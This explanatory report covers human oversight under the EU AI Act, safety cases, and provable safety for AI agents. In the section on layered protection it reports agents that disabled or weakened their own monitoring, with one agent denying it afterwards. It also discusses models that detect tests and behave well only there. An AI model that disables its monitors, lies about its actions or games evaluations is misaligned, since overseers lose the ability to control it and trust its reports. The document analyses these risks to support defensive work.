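Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and it must monitor the system. If it has reason to think that normal use creates a serious enough risk, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months.

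For the grid software, the provider might display the measurements behind each recommendation. The deployer would have to make sure that an operator on a night shift can reject a recommendation without a manager's approval. The stop button needs more thought because the grid keeps running after operators switch off the software. The software can halt in a safe state only if operators have another way to detect overloads and have practised using it.

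To control a system, a person needs information, competence, authority, a working means of intervention and time. The two articles cover the first four but do not mention time, although the word "effectively" arguably implies it.

For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is meant to prevent, for example, a guard detaining someone because of a false match. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate, although a false match in these areas can lead to someone losing their liberty.

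How much the second person helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each of them wrongly confirms 20 percent of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). But suppose 15 percent of false matches are lookalikes who fool everybody, and each person independently confirms about 6 percent of the rest. Each still makes mistakes on 20 percent overall, but now both confirm

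0.15 + 0.85 × 0.06² ≈ 15%

so the second person prevents only about a quarter of the errors. Separate verification guards against carelessness much better than it guards against a poor image.

### Late standards and new dates

Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Without a standard, a provider has to argue that it complies with general terms in the Act, such as "appropriate".

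Standards also affect who carries out the assessment. A provider of biometric identification software can assess its own software if it fully applies harmonised standards. If those standards don't exist and the Commission has not issued its own specifications instead, the provider must use a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the high-risk duties. The European Parliament and Council said a main reason was that the standards were not ready in time, and they also cited delays in setting up national authorities. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties were due to start.

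| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as power grids and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

On 19 October 2026, 11 weeks after the original start date, the Commission announced that it had published the reference to EN 18286, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). EN 18286 is a quality management standard, which covers how a company organises its work. Providers still need other standards to learn how accurate a grid monitor should be or how to test its overseers. In November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards bodies work, whose committees will produce much of the Act's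 practical content.

The delay is defensible, since companies would otherwise have had to guess what authorities would accept. But providers could already follow parts of the Act without a standard, for example by setting their test thresholds in advance. National authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), though they cannot yet use them to enforce the high-risk duties.

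The transitional rules are a bigger weakness. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the duties start, it can keep selling that model without meeting them unless the design changes significantly. A grid monitor released in November 2027 could stay on the market indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For other systems, companies have an incentive to leave an old design unchanged, even if a redesign would make it safer.

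No outcome data exist on the high-risk duties because nobody has had to comply with them yet. But researchers can already test one assumption behind them, that a person free to reject a bad recommendation will usually do so.

### An experiment with biased recommendations

The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested this for hiring and lending. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, combined an online experiment with interviews and workshops. In the experiment, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to, with recommendations from software that the researchers had programmed to be either fair or discriminatory. Some decision-makers later replayed the experiment while thinking aloud and helped to design improvements to the software.

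Gaudeul and colleagues report that the participants followed the recommendations in 55 percent of cases, whether or not the software was biased. According to the EU Policy Lab's earlier summary, *Fair decision-making* (2024), the same overseers "largely ignored AI advice". Both can be true, because people can agree with software by coincidence. If every decision were a choice between two applicants, someone who never looked at the recommendation could still match it about half the time.

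The more useful measure is the difference between two rates:

selectivity = Pr(follow | fair advice) − Pr(follow | biased advice)

A good overseer might follow 80 percent of fair recommendations and 30 percent of biased ones, a selectivity of 50 percentage points. In this experiment, selectivity was about zero. Participants rejected 45 percent of the system's recommendations, but they rejected biased ones no more often than fair ones. An inspector who looked only at the override rate might have concluded that oversight was working well.

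The result applies most directly to hiring and lending. Discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, and a person looking at a few applicants may be unable to see it. A grid operator can compare a recommendation with the meter readings, and may do better. Even so, the experiment shows that giving people the power to overrule a flawed system does not by itself correct it. The remedy for hidden bias is probably to analyse the logs of many decisions together.

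### Whether to require proof that oversight works

Ben Green of the University of Michigan raised a broader objection in his 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which reviewed 41 such policies. He concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies require, and argued that the policies therefore make things worse by legitimising flawed tools. For example, an agency that buys an inaccurate system for scoring welfare claims can answer its critics by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and that official may then be blamed for the system's errors.

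Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review this justification before the agency could adopt the tool. Walter (2023) similarly argued in a policy brief on the draft AI Act that lawmakers should rely on human overseers only where their effectiveness has been proved for the case at hand.

Human oversight of algorithms has had mixed results. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* mentions child welfare workers who corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice. It also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. A regulator therefore cannot assume either that oversight will work in a new setting or that it will fail.

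Defenders of the Act can reply that oversight is one safeguard among several. Article 14 supports this reply, because it describes oversight as particularly important for risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. A system with good data, thorough testing and a reliable backup may be safe even if its overseer misses most of its errors.

This reply works only if the provider does not use the overseer to excuse weaknesses in the other layers. If the provider assumes overseers will catch 90 percent of dangerous advice but they catch only 20 percent, eight times as much gets through as it calculated. A provider that has not measured how much its overseers catch should assume they catch none.

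Green's proposal also has drawbacks. Trials take time, and an agency that keeps its old procedure while it waits will keep making the same mistakes. A fair test would therefore compare staff using the tool with staff working without it, as in the MASAI trial, rather than demand that overseers catch every error. Where real failures are rare, operators could work simulated shifts in which some recommendations are wrong.

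The EU could require such tests without rewriting the Act. Article 9 already requires providers to test whether their systems meet all the high-risk requirements, which include effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that it is hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough. Sufficient understanding is hard to define, but the share of planted errors that people catch is easy to count, and a harmonised standard could require providers to report it. Deployers would need to repeat the test with their own staff, because operators who do well in a provider's simulator may do much worse alone on a night shift.

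## General-purpose models and agents: safety cases and proofs of safety

A grid monitor or a collision avoidance network has one job, so engineers can at least try to write down what it must do. A general-purpose model has no fixed task, and people use the same model to draft letters, ask about symptoms and write software. They can also run it as an agent, which carries out a long series of steps by itself with tools such as a web browser or a company's code. In October 2026, people inside and outside the AI companies were publicly arguing about whether safety engineering can cover such systems.

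### Robinson's call for layers of protection

Early that month David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained in *The Atlantic* why he had resigned. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. He wanted AI companies to adopt the slow planning and redundant safeguards of the aviation and nuclear industries, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

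Later in October OpenAI reported that some of its own agents, while doing routine work, had disabled or weakened the systems that monitored them. One agent then denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI could not yet tell whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

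Either explanation is a problem for layered protection, because layers work best when they fail independently. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 jobs, and its monitor misses 1 in 100 harmful actions. If the two failures are independent, harm gets through in

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or 1 job in 100,000. Now suppose the agent also switches the monitor off in a tenth of the harmful jobs. Then the rate is

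0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00011

which is about 11 times as high. Nuclear engineers have a similar problem with fires and floods, which can disable several safeguards at once, and they keep the safeguards physically separate for that reason. An AI company can likewise store a monitor's settings where no agent can change them.

Companies can follow much of Robinson's advice without new science, for example by requiring two people to approve a risky test or leaving more time between launches. But nuclear engineers also know much of what each layer has to stop, because they have analysed how a reactor can fail. AI companies need an equivalent analysis, and some researchers propose organising it as a safety case, as Waymo does for its taxis.

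### What a safety case for a frontier model contains

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, explain why safety cases could help companies govern themselves and help governments regulate them. The debate is still young, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, are already rethinking its foundations. For a coding agent that an AI company uses internally, a safety case might look like this:

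| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| System boundary | The model, its tools and permissions, the monitor, and the staff who respond to alerts |
| Setting | Software work inside the company for six months |
| Claim | The chance that the agent causes a major security breach is below an agreed level |
| Argument from lack of capability | The agent could not cause such a breach even if nobody were watching |
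| Argument from safeguards | It might be able to, but its permissions and the monitor would stop it |
| Argument from alignment | It could get past the safeguards but would not try |

*Safety Cases* (2024) recommends splitting an AI system into subsystems, such as an agent together with a classifier that checks its outputs. Developers first ask whether any subsystem could cause an unacceptable outcome alone, then whether several could do so by interacting. For example, an agent could disable a monitor, and a team that tested the two separately could miss this.

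The argument from lack of capability is the simplest of the three because it doesn't depend on what the model tries to do or whether any safeguard works. Testers can support it by showing that they tried hard to get the model to do the dangerous thing and could not. But the argument stops holding as models improve, and for some dangers it already has. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) reports that current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them.

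The argument from safeguards needs evidence that people who try to defeat the safeguards cannot do so, and the evidence has to cover attempts by the agent as well as by outsiders. The argument from alignment is the hardest to support. Robinson complained that the industry has not even defined alignment, let alone achieved it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines one attempt, in which developers train a model by having AI systems argue against each other before a judge. The argument rests on four claims:

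1. The model has become good at the debate game.
2. Doing well in the debate game means that the model is mostly honest.
3. The model will not become much less honest in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

Developers can measure the first, but the second is an open research problem. The fourth makes the case unsuitable for any use in which one lie could kill someone.

Bowman discusses Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4. The analysis took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report with nine representative routes to catastrophic harm. Bowman says that work on a real deployment exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed, and that the traditional division into capability, alignment and safeguards was inadequate for current models. A company that releases a new model every few months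 would struggle to finish a six-month analysis before each release, so it would have to reuse much of the previous safety case and show that the reused parts still apply.

### What 10,000 clean tests support

*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* uses the example of a charity whose agent can read donor records, query a database and send emails. The charity instructs it not to disclose confidential information. If the agent leaks nothing in 10,000 tests, people may conclude that they saw no leak, that the agent passed its evaluation, that it will not leak in use, or that it cannot leak. Each conclusion needs stronger evidence than the one before, and people often jump from the first to the last.

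If an agent leaks nothing in 10,000 tests, the 3/n rule gives 95 percent confidence that it leaks in fewer than 0.03 percent of cases. That means at most about one leak every two months for a charity with 50 queries a day, but up to 300 leaks a day for a company whose agents do a million jobs a day.

Joshua Clymer, a researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, raises the same problem, that a fault may be too rare to appear in testing but common enough to appear in use. If an agent leaks once in 100,000 jobs, the chance of running 10,000 tests without a leak is e^(−0.1), or about 90 percent. A million jobs would produce about ten leaks.

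The 3/n rule also assumes that tests resemble real use, but models are getting better at detecting tests, as Robinson pointed out. If a model recognises 90 percent of its tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 1,000 tests are informative, and the limit rises from 0.03 to 0.3 percent. If it recognises every test, the clean record provides no limit. A separate test team can look for ordinary distribution shift by collecting fresh data. Here, however, the difference between test and use comes partly from the model's own behaviour, so fresh data help only if the model cannot distinguish them from real work.

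Restricting the agent's permissions would serve the charity better than running more tests. Unlike an instruction to the model, a permission limits what the agent can do. If the agent's database account cannot read donors' addresses, the agent cannot leak them from that database, however it behaves. The restriction also makes the agent less useful.

### Long's objection

Austin Long, a doctoral student in the University of York's safety assurance community, doubts that safety engineers know how to do what Robinson wants. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) argues that anyone who applies safety engineers' methods to a highly capable AI system immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, the branch of theory concerned with what an agent is and what it means for one to have goals. These problems arise in three basic parts of a safety case.

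Engineers draw a system's boundary around the parts they control and leave the rest of the world outside. They can draw it too tightly, so that nobody deals with some of the risks they are responsible for, or too widely, so that they have to answer for things they cannot control. A tank with a valve and a sensor keeps the same parts, but an agent can install software, start a program that keeps running after its job has ended, or ask another company's agent for help. It is unclear whether these additions are parts of the system or effects it has on the world. *Embedded Agency as a lens on LLM systems* traces a related difficulty to the classical theory of rational agents, which treats an agent as separate from its environment even though real agents are part of theirs.

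**The operational domain.** Safety engineers do not normally try to show that a machine is safe in contrived situations it was not designed for. But companies sell general-purpose models for almost any task, so there may be no such situations to exclude. Long adds that a safety argument usually covers intended use, not hostile use. That division is hard to keep when the system itself may work around its safeguards.

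A saw's blade guard must prevent cut hands, but the harms a general-purpose agent must avoid are harder to specify. Long notes that definitions of harm vary, and a capable agent can affect people in far more ways than a saw can. Suppose an agent that handles a company's purchasing switches to a cheaper supplier, and the old supplier goes bankrupt. Most people would call this ordinary business, but they might think differently if the agent had first spread a false rumour about the old supplier.

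The best reply is that a safety case concerns one system in one use, so nobody has to assure "the AI" in general. A company can choose a use for which the terms are clear without a theory of agency. For the charity's agent, the permissions set the boundary, the domain is donor administration, and the harm is disclosure of donors' data.

Safety engineers have also begun to try harder cases. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies three of their methods to a coding agent working inside a frontier AI company, which is close to the situation OpenAI reported on. The researchers identified hazardous scenarios that current frameworks do not address. They continued each analysis until the public information ran out, then listed what companies would have to disclose for it to go further. The missing information was facts about the company, and supplying those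 does not require agent foundations.

This reply succeeds for narrow uses but only partly for broad ones. An incomplete list of hazardous scenarios is still useful, but claiming that the total risk is below some level requires confidence that the list leaves out nothing important. Nobody has a good way to establish that for an agent with wide permissions and many possible tasks. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to widen an agent's permissions once it works well, and the original safety case then no longer applies. Long's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a safety case for a general-purpose agent as a whole, but little reason to skip the analysis, because without it the company would be deploying the same agent with less idea of how it could fail.

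### What California, New York and Illinois require

Three American states have passed laws regulating frontier model developers. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), which is the source for the Illinois audits.

| State | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
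| New York (RAISE Act) | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The New York duties apply to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

A framework describes how a company intends to manage risk, so it is not a safety case. A company could publish a sensible framework and still have weak evidence about its latest model. The reporting duties should help more than they might seem to, because safety engineers learn a great deal from incidents, and a shortage of such information limited the analysis of the coding agent. The Illinois audits could add an outside check on what companies publish. According to *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026), gaps also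 remain in liability for harm caused by agents, especially for model developers.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want much stronger evidence than a well-argued report. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues described a family of approaches they call guaranteed safe AI, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Each has three parts:

- **A world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's surroundings behave and how its actions affect them.
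- **A safety specification** states, in terms of that model, what must not happen.
- **A verifier** produces a proof or a similar assurance that the system meets the specification in the world model. It may instead prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The method resembles the proofs for collision avoidance networks, but the proof also covers the surroundings. A tank with an inlet valve is a simple example.

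The tank holds 100 litres, and L is the amount in it now. Every minute, a small neural network reads L and lets in u litres. People draw off w litres, which can be anything from 0 to 6 but never more than the tank contains. The world model is

next L = L + u − w

and the specification is that L must never exceed 100. The verifier first proves a property of the network, that for every L from 0 to 100,

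u ≤ 100 − L

Since w is never negative, it follows that

next L ≤ L + (100 − L) − 0 = 100

So if the tank does not overflow in one minute, it does not overflow in the next. If it starts at 100 litres or less, it therefore never overflows, and no amount of testing could establish this.

The proof's value also depends on the specification. A network that always keeps the valve shut satisfies it, but if the tank supplies cooling water to a reactor, the real danger is an empty tank, which the proof does not rule out.

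### What the proof leaves out

Critics of such guarantees point out that a proof covers only the model, which may differ from the world. Suppose the tank's sensor can read up to 3 litres low. A network that fills the tank to the limit could then take it to 103 litres. The engineers can fix this by including the sensor error in the world model and tightening the requirement on the network. If the reading is r, they might require u ≤ 97 − r when r is below 97 and u = 0 otherwise.

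Other errors can't be fixed this way. If the valve leaks a tenth of a litre a minute when shut, and nobody draws any water, a full tank overflows whatever the network does. Engineers who know about the leak will find that no controller can meet the specification and will fit an overflow pipe. If they don't know about it, the tank overflows even though their proof is mathematically correct. A world model of the Moerdijk plant would probably have included the mistaken assumption that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst, and a verifier could then have proved the start-up procedure safe.

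Let ε be the proven limit on the probability of harm if the model is adequate, and δ the probability that it is not. Then

Pr(harm) ≤ ε + δ

A better proof lowers only ε. If the proof puts ε at one in a billion but engineers think there is a 1 percent chance that their model leaves out something important, they can guarantee only that the risk is no more than about 1 percent. The true risk may be much lower, since an inadequate model does not always lead to harm, but the proof cannot establish that.

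In a related proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, a system weighs many theories of the world and calculates a limit on the probability of harm. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that the guarantee requires one of the theories to be correct. It argues that, for a system that works in open-ended domains, checking this means checking that its model of the world is adequate, which is much the same as the original safety problem.

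The world model that Dalrymple and colleagues propose needs to include only the effects that bear on the specification, and where possible it should exaggerate the dangers, as the allowance for sensor error does. That is realistic for a tank. But for an AI model that talks to millions of people about their health, money and relationships, the world model would have to describe how people react to advice, and nobody has a model that comes close to doing this. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on a British programme based on these ideas, defends the approach even if its most ambitious version turns out to be impossible, because he thinks it is a useful standard for judging what other methods achieve. That is reasonable, but such a standard would not guarantee that a system is safe.

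### Proofs about very large models

The size of current models is a separate obstacle. The National Academies concluded that researchers cannot feasibly scale existing verification methods to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses. They called for new approaches in the spirit of "trust but verify". Verification programs have improved since then, but large language models can have more than a thousand times as many parameters as the 138-million-parameter image classifier in the 2026 verification contest.

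Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by proving something about a simpler part of the system. Suppose a huge language model now chooses how much water to let into the tank. Nobody can prove anything useful about the model, so the engineers put a small program between it and the valve. If the model asks for u litres, the valve lets in

the smaller of u and 100 − L

The same proof that the tank never overflows then holds for any model, whatever its size, even one that selects commands to make the tank overflow. The engineers only have to verify the small program and ensure that the model cannot alter it.

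This works because "too much water" is easy to define and turning off the tap is safe. A program that checks medical advice would have to identify harmful advice, which is most of what makes giving medical advice difficult. The method therefore extends to some uses of general-purpose models, mainly those where the model acts through a narrow interface that engineers understand.

### What changes when AI writes the proofs

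Formal proof used to be too laborious for most engineers to use. AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs of major theorems. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science, along with a version for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). If the checker is sound and the statement being proved is the right one, people can rely on such a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it, because the checker accepts only valid steps.

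Before anyone can prove that a hospital ventilator or a power grid is safe, somebody has to write down what must be proved, whereas a famous conjecture already has an agreed statement. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for the British programme, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them as AI takes over the search for proofs. People will have to audit both carefully.

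In safety engineering terms, AI is reducing the time and money that verification takes, but much of validation remains to be done. This is a large gain where verification was the bottleneck. An engineer who can get a proof in an hour can try ten versions of a specification in the time one used to take, and learn from each counterexample. Proof could also spread to ordinary products whose makers could never have afforded it before.

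But making proofs easier to produce brings a new risk. An AI system that searches for a design it can prove safe may find one that exploits a loophole in the specification, such as a valve that never opens. The more designs it tries, the more likely this is. A person who would have noticed the problem while writing the proof by hand may now see only a report that the proof succeeded.

AI can also draft specifications, look for cases they overlook, and compare a world model with measurements from the real system. It cannot prove which risks people are willing to accept, and it cannot discover a leaking valve unless someone gives it data that shows the leak. Building a world model also takes people's time. One team on the British programme interviewed more than 80 professionals from the biopharmaceutical industry while modelling the industry's supply chains.

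### Where the Safeguarded AI programme stands

The programme, called Safeguarded AI, belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. It is the largest test so far of Dalrymple's ideas, with a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple was the first director of the programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

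ARIA originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build a consensus that companies should release powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers", which would check the AI's actions before they took effect. The small program in front of the tank's valve is a very simple gatekeeper.

ARIA has since changed the plan substantially. In late 2025 it cancelled a strand of work in which a dedicated team would have adapted machine learning models to use the programme's tools. The programme's leaders had come to expect that ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the necessary abilities. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), one of them also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have been selected. The £18 million set aside for the cancelled work went to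 building the tools for modelling and proof.

ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for machines and processes in the physical world and moved its main applications to cybersecurity. Existing projects on physical systems could run to their scheduled end. Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple remains as technical adviser. Ammann also writes that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

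ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, which makes secure software more urgent. Cybersecurity is also the area where a world model is easiest to get right. A programming language has exact rules, so a proof about a program depends on far fewer guesses than a proof about a chemical plant. seL4, a formally verified operating-system core, is a good precedent. It withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The new focus improves the programme's chances of producing something useful by 2027, but success in cybersecurity would be only weak evidence that the approach works for hospitals or power grids. Ammann still hopes to extend the approach to them as the tools mature.

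ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, with targets that range from code on millions of Android devices to the containment of AI agents. Containment is the most relevant of these to general-purpose systems. Proving that an agent cannot reach its monitor's settings, or any network outside a fixed list, would not require engineers to specify everything the agent should do. The proof would give them a system boundary that holds for the channels they have modelled, which is part of what Long finds missing. The boundary would not stop harmful advice or faulty code that a person accepts from the agent and takes outside it.
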